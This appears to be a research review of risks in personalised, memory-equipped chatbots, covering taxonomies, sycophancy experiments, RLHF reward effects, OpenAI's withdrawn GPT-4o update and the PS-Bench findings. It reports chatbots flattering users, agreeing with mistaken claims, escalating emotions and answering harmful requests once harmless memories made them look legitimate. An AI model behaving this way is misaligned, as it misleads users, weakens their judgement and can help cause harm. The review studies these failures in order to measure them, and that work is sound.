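The effect of a user's words on the reply is the one researchers have tested most thoroughly on recent models. The debates used GPT-4o, and the studies of dialect, names and past conversations included models as recent as GPT-5.2. The 2023 study and the later comparison of machines, tools and companions also give direct experimental evidence that a description affects people's beliefs.

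There is much less evidence for the step between these two, from what people believe to what they write. It consists mainly of the tone of conversations with GPT-3 and ELIZA, and of what a few interviewees said they did. Fabes and colleagues argue that by the five-hundredth exchange with a chatbot, the user has helped to shape the system. Memory makes that plausible, but they offer it as a theoretical framework, not a measurement. The claim that such loops contribute to delusional spirals, in which a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other, is also an inference.

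Applying the Barnum effect to chatbot advice is also an inference, since Lee's participants read fixed predictions instead of chatting. The message experiments also took place in a different setting, so we can only infer from them that people are more likely to follow a chatbot's general answer if they take it as personal.

One experiment could measure both of the effects described at the start. Write R(e, y) for how personal a user finds reply y, where e is 1 if she expects the chatbot to know her and 0 if she doesn't. Let y₁ be the reply to the message she writes with that expectation, and y₀ the reply to the message she writes without it. The total effect of the expectation then has two parts:

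R(1, y₁) − R(0, y₀) = [R(1, y₀) − R(0, y₀)] + [R(1, y₁) − R(1, y₀)]

The first bracket changes only the expectation, so it measures the effect on reading. The second changes only the reply, so it measures the effect of what she wrote. Suppose the average ratings are 3.0 for R(0, y₀), 4.5 for R(1, y₀) and 5.0 for R(1, y₁). Of the 2.0-point increase, 1.5 would come from reading and 0.5 from writing.

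R(1, y₀) is the difficult quantity to measure, because participants must write their question without expecting the chatbot to know them, then read the answer with that expectation. Researchers could arrange this by waiting until participants have sent their question before telling them that the chatbot knows them. This would work for a single exchange but not for a long conversation, because the expectation would affect everything participants wrote next.

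## How do researchers classify the risky patterns?

Researchers have drawn up several lists of what can go wrong with personalised chatbots. The lists only partly overlap because some researchers asked who might be harmed, while others asked what users had experienced, which design choices were to blame, or at what stage of producing an answer the tailoring went wrong. The same incident can therefore count as a serious fault on one list and not appear on another.

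### Who could be harmed?

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, set out the benefits and risks of personalised language models before ChatGPT had a memory feature. They began with existing taxonomies of AI risks, then reviewed research on training models with human feedback and on earlier personalised language software. They revised the list in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), which has two levels of risk:

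- For individuals: the effort of giving feedback, dependency, reinforcement of existing biases, profiling, anthropomorphism (treating the system as human) and loss of privacy.
- For society: unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, job losses and environmental damage.

Kirk and colleagues place benefits and risks side by side because the two often have the same source. A very useful model may make people depend on it, and one that seems empathetic may lead them to disclose more than is wise. Risks to individuals and to society are also hard to separate. A chatbot that confirms a person's prejudice reinforces that person's misunderstanding, and may make society more divided if it does the same for millions.

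The risks also depend on how the system learns about the user. Profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when it infers traits, while explicit ratings from users do more to reinforce selection bias, the narrowing of what they see. (In the 2023 version, "implicit personalisation" has another meaning. It refers to developers fitting a model to the small group of paid workers who rate its answers.)

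### Which of these predictions have researchers tested?

Researchers have tested profiling most thoroughly, in the studies of names, dialects, hobbies and past conversations. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) extends this work to politics. Models shifted their political stance when users disclosed their identity or their opinions, and disclosing both produced a smaller shift than the sum of the two separate shifts.

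Research on bias reinforcement has mostly tested whether models' answers change, rather than whether those answers harden people's beliefs. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that models tended to agree more when they had this context. The evidence on polarisation has a similar gap. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that models may adapt their political stance to a user's wording or biography, but it used invented users, so it could not measure changes in people's views. However, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite research on AI search in which people's opinions did become more polarised, even with a model designed to be neutral, which suggests that the conversational format was partly responsible.

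Results on dependency and anthropomorphism are mixed. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, with 992 participants, changes in how close people felt to the chatbot came more from repeated use than from personalisation, though five days is a short time for dependency to develop. An earlier trial they describe found that giving a chatbot access to past chats made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but didn't affect their social or emotional health.

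Malicious use includes persuasion, and its effect seems to depend on what the system tailors. Akbulut and colleagues summarise one study in which personalised political arguments had only a small additional effect, and another in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were clearly more influential than general ones. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked investments with an AI adviser. Tailoring the argument to their circumstances changed their decisions, but matching their conversational style had no statistically significant effect.

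Experiments on conversations cannot test the predictions about access, jobs and the environment, which concern whole economies.

### What did users experience?

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) built their taxonomy from users' accounts. They surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems who had had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. After discarding unusable answers, they had 290 incidents, about 70% involving ChatGPT. Two researchers drafted categories from a quarter of the responses, four refined them, and seven people with mental health experience reviewed the result in workshops.

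The taxonomy separates what the chatbot did from what the person felt and from the person's circumstances:

- 19 behaviours, in four groups: harmful or inappropriate content, manipulation and psychological control, violations of trust and safety, and poor delivery, such as emotional insensitivity.
- 21 impacts, in six groups: effects on people's relationship with AI, their behaviour, emotions, sense of safety, mental health and identity.
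- 15 contexts, in three groups: a person's background, their psychological state and what they were using the chatbot for.

One participant mentioned hearing noises at home, and the chatbot suggested a link to their past schizophrenia. The participant began to distrust their own senses. Another felt watched because a chatbot had used personal information despite their privacy settings. But too little tailoring also caused distress. Some people who wanted personal advice felt unsupported when the chatbot couldn't fit its answer to their situation.

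Separating behaviour from impact is useful because the same behaviour can have different impacts. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with composite characters based on the survey. After a harmful suggestion, one character only loses trust in the chatbot, while another, who struggles with her body image, is physically harmed.

The method is good at finding harms that experts might not have thought of, but less good at identifying causes, because participants decided for themselves what had upset them. About half said the experience had interfered with their daily activities, but all the participants were chosen because they had had a bad experience.

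### Which design choices are to blame?

"Dark patterns" are deceptive or manipulative designs, such as a website that makes it easy to accept cookies and tedious to refuse them. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a Center for Democracy & Technology report by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), lists 37 that could apply to chatbots. The researchers collected patterns from earlier research on other technologies, kept the relevant ones, worked out how each might appear in a chatbot and looked for examples.

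Joshi and colleagues classify patterns from the user's perspective, so a pattern can count as risky even if nobody intended to deceive. Flattery that emerges from training counts in the same way as a button designed to mislead. They argue that design is still partly responsible for these patterns, because some platforms have them and others don't.

The 37 patterns fall into five areas: data and memory exploitation, misleading information, reduced autonomy, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money. The nine patterns under data and memory mostly concern how companies obtain and keep information. They include saving every chat by default, making data hard to delete and giving a false impression of privacy. When the researchers told Meta's chatbot they wanted to share a secret, it promised not to "tell a soul", although employees of chatbot companies may have access to chat logs.

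How a chatbot uses the information mostly falls under other areas. The researchers class both excessive agreement and "emotional manipulation through hyper-personalization" as forms of false emotional connection. An example of the second is a chatbot mentioning a user's past loneliness to keep them talking. Some entries are only possibilities. The researchers had not seen a chatbot company threaten to erase a user's memories unless the user paid, and they had no evidence of companies deliberately targeting users at vulnerable moments.

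One of the data patterns, prompting people to share more than they intended, conflicts with a common remedy for bad guesses, which is to ask the user for more information. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which they asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture, and both asked for the room's dimensions, the existing furniture and the budget. The researchers concede that such questions can be helpful. Whether they are a fault depends on whether the chatbot needs the information to answer and what the company does with it afterwards.

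### At what stage does the tailoring go wrong?

Benchmark designers need faults they can score in a model's answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues link each of their three faults to a stage of producing an answer: irrelevant details to using the context, narrowing to choosing what to include, and sycophancy to deciding what to aim for. *OP-Bench* includes repetition instead of narrowing, and scores it by comparing the answers a model gives to several different questions.

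Feng and colleagues compare how much a stored preference should have affected an answer with how much it did. If the answer offers only tailored suggestions when it should have included general ones, they call the error a filter bubble. If it mixes tailored and general suggestions when the user needed only one kind, it contains redundant information. If it ignores a preference that mattered, it is under-personalised. They also classify two faults in the text itself, impractical suggestions and wordiness. To check that these categories matched real errors, they examined 200 failures, half of them from a commercial assistant.

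*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) covers intent legitimation, in which harmless memories make a harmful request look acceptable. The other benchmarks don't cover this fault.

| Source | Starting question | Basis for the categories | Categories closest to unintended personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Who could be harmed? | Earlier taxonomies and research | Profiling, bias reinforcement, dependency, privacy |
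| Chandra and colleagues | What did users experience? | 290 reported incidents | Emotional insensitivity, over-accommodation, perceived intrusion |
| Joshi and colleagues | Which design choice is to blame? | Known dark patterns, with chatbot examples | Default sharing, sycophancy, hyper-personalisation |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | At what stage did the answer go wrong? | Stages of personalisation | Irrelevant details, narrowing, sycophancy |
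| *OP-Bench* | How did the answer overuse memory? | Research on dialogue and recommender systems | Irrelevance, sycophancy, repetition |
| Feng and colleagues | Did the preference get the right weight? | Earlier research and 200 failures | Filter bubble, redundant information, under-personalisation |
| *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* | Did memory make a harmful request look acceptable? | Tests of assistants with memory | Intent legitimation |

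### A break-up in career advice

Suppose Nadia tells a chatbot in March that her partner has left her, and the product saves a note about it. In October she asks whether to accept a promotion that requires moving to another city. The chatbot says that after such a painful break-up she should stay near her friends. It doesn't mention that she could ask for a later start date.

On Kirk and colleagues' list of risks, the saved note falls under privacy, and the assumption that Nadia is still fragile resembles profiling. But they also list usefulness and empathy as benefits, and the same reply could count as either. Their taxonomy covers the reply's possible risks and benefits but does not determine whether the reply was a mistake.

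Under Chandra and colleagues' taxonomy, the classification depends on how Nadia reacts to the reply. If it brings back painful memories, the impact is a triggered negative emotion, and her personal history is part of the context. If she wonders what else the chatbot has kept, the impact is perceived intrusion. If she finds the reply thoughtful, there is no harm to classify.

Joshi and colleagues' categories focus on what the product did in March. It may have saved the conversation by default or made the note hard to delete, and either would be a fault even if Nadia were delighted with the advice. The reply itself would count as hyper-personalisation if the chatbot used the break-up to manipulate her feelings, perhaps to prolong the conversation.

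The benchmark designers would find fault with October's answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues would count the mention of the break-up as irrelevant personalisation and the missing option as narrowing. *OP-Bench* has a category for "baiting" questions, which seem to concern something in the user's history but don't, and Nadia's question may be one. However, these labels assume that her break-up is irrelevant to the decision. If she had said in September that she wanted to be near her friends this year, Feng and colleagues could count leaving out that preference as under-personalisation.

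The classifications therefore differ on whether anything went wrong, when it happened and how to fix it. Deleting the note would protect Nadia's privacy but could produce the kind of generic answer that some participants in Chandra and colleagues' study found unsupportive. Teaching the model to ignore irrelevant notes would improve the answer but leave the note in storage. A gentler tone might spare her feelings without restoring the missing option.

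### Patterns that researchers can examine separately

The categories are too different to merge into one list, but the evidence allows separate tests of five patterns:

- Stereotyped inference, where the model guesses a trait and answers to fit the stereotype. Researchers can change the cues and keep the question the same.
- Misplaced or narrowing use of personal details. Researchers can add a detail the question doesn't need, then check whether it appears in the answer and which useful options disappear.
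- Excessive agreement. Researchers can reverse the user's stated opinion and see whether the answer reverses too.
- Weakened refusals. Researchers can make the same harmful request with and without a harmless personal history.
- Emotional escalation, where the chatbot intensifies the feelings in a conversation. Researchers need to follow several exchanges, because each reply may look reasonable by itself.

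Escalation is the hardest of these patterns to study, partly because responsible researchers try to prevent it. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues saw their model escalate the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions for every group before the main trial. This protected participants, but it also means the trial can't show how much escalation personalisation would have caused under the original instructions.

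Several of the patterns overlap. Stereotyped inference can cause narrowing, as when models advised women more often than men to sell crafts. It can also lead a model to endorse a view the user doesn't hold, if the model guesses their politics wrongly. Excessive agreement can contribute to escalation if the chatbot accepts a distressed person's bleakest interpretation of events. It can also weaken a refusal, for instance if Nadia asks how to get into her former partner's email and the chatbot accepts that she deserves to know the truth. But a harmless history could also weaken a refusal, even if it contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so excessive agreement and weakened refusals need separate tests.

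These categories don't show how often each harm occurs. Kirk and colleagues did not rank their risks by probability, and Chandra and colleagues recruited only people who had already had a bad experience. Repetition questions make up 52% of *OP-Bench* because the researchers wrote that many, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat themselves.

A count of risky behaviour can greatly overstate harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied emotional reliance on companion chatbots and recorded behaviour and harm separately. Of 114 conversations donated by 110 adults, 63.2% showed behaviour associated with over-reliance and 10.5% showed observable harm. The donors were volunteers, so neither figure gives the rate among users in general, and some harm may not have appeared in the chats.

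## When does knowing the user make a chatbot agree too readily?

Chatbots often agree too readily even with people they know nothing about, so researchers have to work out what personal information adds.

Researchers also have to separate excessive agreement from justified agreement. If a user says that payments on a variable mortgage can rise, the chatbot should agree, because the claim is true. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only "inappropriate agreement", where a model goes along with a claim it should have corrected or qualified.

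### How often chatbots side with users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people. Their paper, which appeared in *Science*, is about agreement in general and not about memory. They did not vary what a model knew about the user from earlier conversations. They measured how often answers endorsed something the user had done or was planning to do:

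- On 3,027 requests for general advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The forum's users had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong.
- On 6,560 descriptions of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

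The 87% is inferred by adding 48 percentage points to the human rate of 39%. Cheng and colleagues write that the models' rate on advice questions was 48% higher than people's, but they almost certainly mean percentage points, because they label each model's result with its difference from the human rate. The rates for advice and harmful actions also leave out answers that took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the advice questions.

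The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit voters had blamed in a dispute, then read an answer that either sided with them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

People who got the agreeing answers felt more "in the right", by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the answer came from a human significantly changed these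 judgements.

These experiments compared agreement with criticism, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from each. Some of the gap may exist because criticism made people more contrite. The researchers included no neutral condition, partly because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with anyone.

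Participants rated the answers that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Developers train models on people's ratings, so preferences like these can affect how models behave.

### How training on ratings can reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training with a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices, increases agreement with a user who is mistaken. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for this kind of training.)

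Suppose that before this training, a share p of the model's answers to a mistaken user agree with the mistake and the rest correct it. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. The share of agreeing answers then becomes

new share = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

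Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. Agreement increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. With p = 0.3, m₁ = 1.5 and m₀ = 1, agreement rises from 30% to about 39%. If the model was nearly certain of the facts, so that p = 0.01, the same m₁ and m₀ raise agreement only from 1% to about 1.5%. Training can therefore increase agreement most where the model was undecided.

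Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared misconceptions is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

Researchers tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

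Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same bias in the ratings themselves, using three public datasets. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, though ties were the most common result. The gap was 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The preference was often strongest where the user was right.

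It was sometimes more harmful. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote for the answer they prefer, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits raters in five countries to study differences in values. Whether a model learns from ratings to flatter people seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they think they are judging.

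Language models can also act as raters, and their marking instructions then matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write instructions for rewarding qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. For "social harmony", Claude's instructions rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with 20 sets of instructions like this agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for instructions that rewarded the opposite qualities. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can encourage agreement. It doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers picked the 20 qualities that seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and randomly chosen qualities had effects in both directions.

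A model can agree too readily without knowing who the user is, but it needs some sign of the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues count a view as the user's even if it emerges gradually over several messages, and memory can also give the model views from earlier conversations. If Daniel asks neutrally whether variable mortgages are a bad deal, the model has no opinion of his to agree with unless the product has saved a note that he thinks variable rates are a trap.

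### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

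The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

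People who press these buttons are usually rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this situation produces the most sycophantic rewards. The case fits their theory but doesn't test it, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the individual changes.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Asking whether users like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because users like flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead.

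OpenAI said it had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The withdrawn update is therefore mainly an example of a bad model personality, and only weak evidence about personalisation.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of personal context directly. For about two weeks, 38 students at US colleges replaced their usual chatbot with the researchers' own, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student had one continuous conversation, asking an average of 90 questions on topics such as coursework, money and cooking.

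To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten disputes from the same Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used, again choosing writers whom the voters had blamed. They had ChatGPT shorten each dispute into a question that any student might ask. In one, the user leaves a friend in an airport for a 17-hour delay and goes to a hotel to sleep. Five models then answered each question in four conditions:

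- with no context
- after synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, which came from no real user and were as long as a participant's conversation
- after a participant's real conversation
- with a memory profile, a summary of the participant's personality of up to 20 sentences that a model had drawn from the conversation

GPT-4o classified an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Its classifications matched the majority label from three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

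| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with real conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

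The changes that Jain and colleagues report as percentages are percentage points, because each comes from a linear regression in which sycophantic answers score 1 and all others score 0. Gemini's rate therefore rose from about 30% to about 75%, whereas a relative increase of 45% would have taken it only to about 44%. The regression gives the change for participants who were neither men nor liberals, but the change did not differ significantly for the other groups.

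Some models also became more sycophantic after the synthetic conversations, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For the first two, the increase is close to that after a real conversation, so much of the effect of real conversations may come from having any long text in the context. Llama's results are less reliable because the model produced gibberish with 55% of the synthetic conversations and 38% of the real ones, and the researchers excluded these.

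An instruction that came with each profile may help explain why the profiles had a large effect. The researchers told the model to respond on the basis of the user's personality when they supplied a profile, but not when they supplied the conversations. They suggest that instructions to personalise may matter more than the context. How accurately a model understood the participant's personality made no significant difference, which also suggests that the details in the profile were not the main cause.

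The rates without context probably overstate the problem. Reddit's voters had read the full stories, and the short versions may leave out what made the writer seem at fault. In one, the writer asks whether it is wrong to want some quiet after work when a friend keeps hosting guests, and a sensible person could say it isn't. But the scenarios were the same in every condition, so any missing details don't explain why the rates rose.

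### When a model can guess the user's politics

Jain and colleagues measured perspective sycophancy, or slanting an answer towards the user's views, by asking Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. Participants saw an answer written with their conversation in the context and one without it, in random order, and rated on a four-point scale how close each was to their own views.

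Having the conversation mattered only when the model could work out the participant's politics, and it made no significant difference on average. The researchers asked each model to describe the participant's political views, and participants rated the descriptions for accuracy. GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants and Claude's for 45%. When a description was very accurate, the policy answers were a quarter to half a point closer to the participant's views than when the model had declined to guess.

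This is what one would expect if a model needs to know an opinion before it can adopt it. However, the same people rated both the descriptions and the policy answers, and the regression did not adjust for how generously each person rated. Someone who gives everything high marks would make the two ratings seem related.

Participants also rated the two answers differently in 48% of pairs. This is weak evidence of personalisation, because a model asked twice for "one policy" may well give two different ones.

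### Profiles that fit the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested more models and used a stricter definition of the fault. They generated 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement, each written for one of 953 invented users, and gave them to 14 models with different kinds of context:

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 points |
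| Conversation with the same or another invented user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Profile of the same user, followed by a long maths and science conversation | +2.42 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long maths and science conversation, no profile | −1.45 points |

The profile that fitted the message increased agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, which suggests that where a product places a profile matters as well as what it contains.

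The user's manner had a larger effect than the profile, and this effect didn't depend on the chatbot remembering anything about the user. With no personal context, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

These results differ from those of Jain and colleagues in two ways. First, long neutral text slightly reduced agreement instead of increasing it. The two studies used different neutral texts and mostly different models, so neither supports a general rule about long conversations. Second, a profile had a much smaller effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies, and its agreement rose by at most 21.4 points here, less than half the 45 points that Jain and colleagues found.

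The studies' results also differ for irrelevant profiles. The students' personalities had little to do with the ten disputes, yet their profiles had large effects in three models. In the later study, a profile that didn't fit the message had almost no effect. The instruction to use the profile could explain the difference. A model told to adapt to somebody's personality may do so by being nicer to them, while a model with no such instruction may ignore a profile that has no bearing on the question.

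Neither study shows how often this happens in real products. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, with invented users and messages written to draw out this behaviour. The students' conversations were real, but their profiles came from a simple summarising method, and commercial memory systems may work differently.

### Warmth and independence

A chatbot can become kinder to someone it knows without giving up its judgement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measures the two effects separately. Affective alignment concerns the chatbot's manner, such as validating feelings and softening advice, while epistemic alignment concerns the substance of what it says, such as adopting the user's beliefs or abandoning a position under pressure.

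One study used descriptions of 500 invented users with random ages, jobs, personalities and other traits. Nine models answered questions with and without one of these descriptions, and were not told how to use it. GPT-4o mini then compared the two answers. If personalisation had no effect, GPT-4o mini would pick the personalised answer about half the time.

| Setting | More validating | More tentative | More accepting of the user's framing |
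|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |

Personalised answers were warmer and more tentative in both personal advice and moral judgement. But in personal advice, they were also much more likely to question how the user saw the problem. The moral judgement setting used Reddit disputes in which the writer was at fault, and personalisation made no difference there to how much responsibility the answers assigned to the user (50.3%).

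The models behaved differently as opponents in a debate. When the user only said that they strongly agreed or disagreed, the personalised reply was the more open and less confident one 70.4% of the time. In a check with one model, a sentence or two of demographic details also had this effect, but a similarly long description of Washington, DC did not. Kelley and Riedl conclude that the effect depends on the model's role, with personalisation making a model more independent as an adviser but less independent as a debating partner.

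The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o mini rated openness by features such as hedging, questions and acknowledgements, but hedging counts as manner in the other two settings. A better test is whether the model changes its position. In ten-round debates, describing the user to the model did not significantly increase how often it switched sides. It switched more often only when the user also argued from personal experience. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o was most likely to shift after a personal story. The increase in switching may be due to the arguments rather than to information about the user.

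The result for advisers may have another explanation. The researchers had reduced each request for advice to a single question, so the personalised answer could draw on much more information than the unpersonalised one. A reply that turns from the question to the user's anxious personality would count as challenging the framing, but it might just be irrelevant personalisation.

### Do these studies conflict?

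Much of the apparent conflict comes from the measures used. Jain and colleagues counted any answer that didn't suggest wrongdoing as agreement, so they couldn't tell whether a model had changed its judgement or only softened its tone and left out the criticism. Suppose Nadia asks whether she was wrong to cancel on a friend. "You should have told her sooner" contains a criticism. "It's understandable that you waited" doesn't, so it would count as agreement, even though the model might only be using a gentler tone.

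Short answers could make this worse. The models in that study had at most 75 words, so reassurance could easily take up the space needed for criticism. Kelley and Riedl allowed about 250 words, enough for a model to comfort Nadia and still tell her she was at fault.

However, both studies measured blame in Reddit disputes, and only one found that personal information reduced it. The results may differ partly because the studies used different models, and partly because one used real profiles and the other used invented ones. The instruction to use the profile is again a strong candidate, since Kelley and Riedl gave none. Repeating the test by Jain and colleagues with the same profiles but no instruction would show how much the instruction contributes.

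The difference between a chatbot's tone and what it says also matters for users. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement changed how people viewed their own conduct, but a warm tone did not. Personalisation that only made answers warmer might therefore do little harm of this kind. But Kelley and Riedl warn that people may mistake consistent warmth and hedging for agreement, even when a careful reading would show that the chatbot had disagreed.

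Kelley and Riedl also tested multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy that had objective answers. The user stated a strong belief in a wrong answer, and the model had to reply with a single letter. The user's claim caused the sycophancy, and adding a description of the user did not systematically make models give in more often.

This is reassuring about irrelevant personal details, but it doesn't cover every way memory could affect a factual answer. The user stated the wrong belief in both conditions, and the descriptions contained only traits such as age and personality, which gave the model nothing new to agree with. A saved opinion could give it something to agree with, and sycophancy increased sharply in the PRISK tests, where profiles included a stated preference. If Daniel once told a chatbot that leaving a fixed mortgage early never costs anything, and the product saved that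 as his view, the mistake would be in the model's context when he later asked about switching lenders, even though his question didn't contain it.

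## How can personal context weaken safeguards in sensitive conversations?

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and to take care with people in distress. Personal context can weaken both safeguards. A saved memory of a harmless hobby can make a dangerous request look innocent, and a long emotional conversation can lead a model to behave less like the careful assistant its developers trained.

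### Harmless memories and harmful requests

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* illustrates intent legitimation with a user who goes hiking. A model refuses a dangerous request when it has no memories of the hiking trips, but with those memories in its context, it takes the request for a question about campfires and answers in detail. The memories are true, and the system collected them from everyday chats without anyone trying to trick the model.

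The researchers built a benchmark, PS-Bench, to measure how often this happens. They created histories of ordinary conversations about work, hobbies and plans for ten simulated users, and stored these histories in five memory systems. They then sent the models harmful requests in eight categories, taken from existing safety tests, and the memory system supplied three memories with each request. For comparison, the same models answered with the same general instructions but no information about the user. An automatic judge counted an answer as unsafe if it accepted the request's premise, followed the instruction and gave details that could help someone do harm.

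| Model | Unsafe answers without memory | Unsafe answers with memory (range across five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Memory raised the rate of unsafe answers by between 15.8% (GPT-4o mini) and 243.7% (DeepSeek) relative to the rate without memory, or by 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points. GPT-4o mini already gave the most unsafe answers without memory, so its small increase is not evidence of strong safeguards. A safety test without memory would rank DeepSeek as much safer than GPT-4o mini, but their rates were similar with memory.

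Averaged over all models and memory systems, adding memory increased unsafe answers most for sexual content, by about 17 percentage points, followed by unethical behaviour (14 points) and financial crime and advice (13 points). The rates for financial requests and self-harm were only 5% to 6% without memory and more than tripled with it. The rate for privacy requests changed least, partly because the users' histories contained no identifying details to leak.

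The content of the memories seems to matter more than the amount. The researchers added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, loneliness or depression, to some users' histories. With GPT-4o, unsafe answers increased mainly in the category that matched the theme, and stayed level or fell in the others. Daniel's note about money might therefore make a model more likely to comply with a request involving fraud, but not one involving hate speech. Mem0, which stores fairly abstract memories, produced the smallest increase in unsafe answers in four of the five models, perhaps because a vague memory gives a model less reason to comply.

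The researchers also wrote 1,986 harmful requests to fit particular users' lives. Without memory, Qwen3-235B gave about as many unsafe answers to these as to the original requests. With memory, it gave far more. The increase was largest for a simulated user who had lost close relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and small for one who mostly discussed daily routines. With only ten users, this is weak evidence that emotional reliance increases the risk.

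To look for the cause, the researchers identified the direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding memories moved harmful requests towards the harmless side. This is consistent with the model misjudging the user's intent, but any text about everyday life might shift the activations in the same way. Unsafe answers also became less common when the researchers reminded the model not to let personal details excuse a request, which is stronger evidence that it misjudges intent.

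PS-Bench uses requests that a model should refuse no matter who asks, and tests each one in isolation. In practice, a user's circumstances can be a good reason to answer. A nurse may need to know which doses of a drug are dangerous, so a model that ignored all personal context would sometimes refuse people it should help.

### When the assistant changes character

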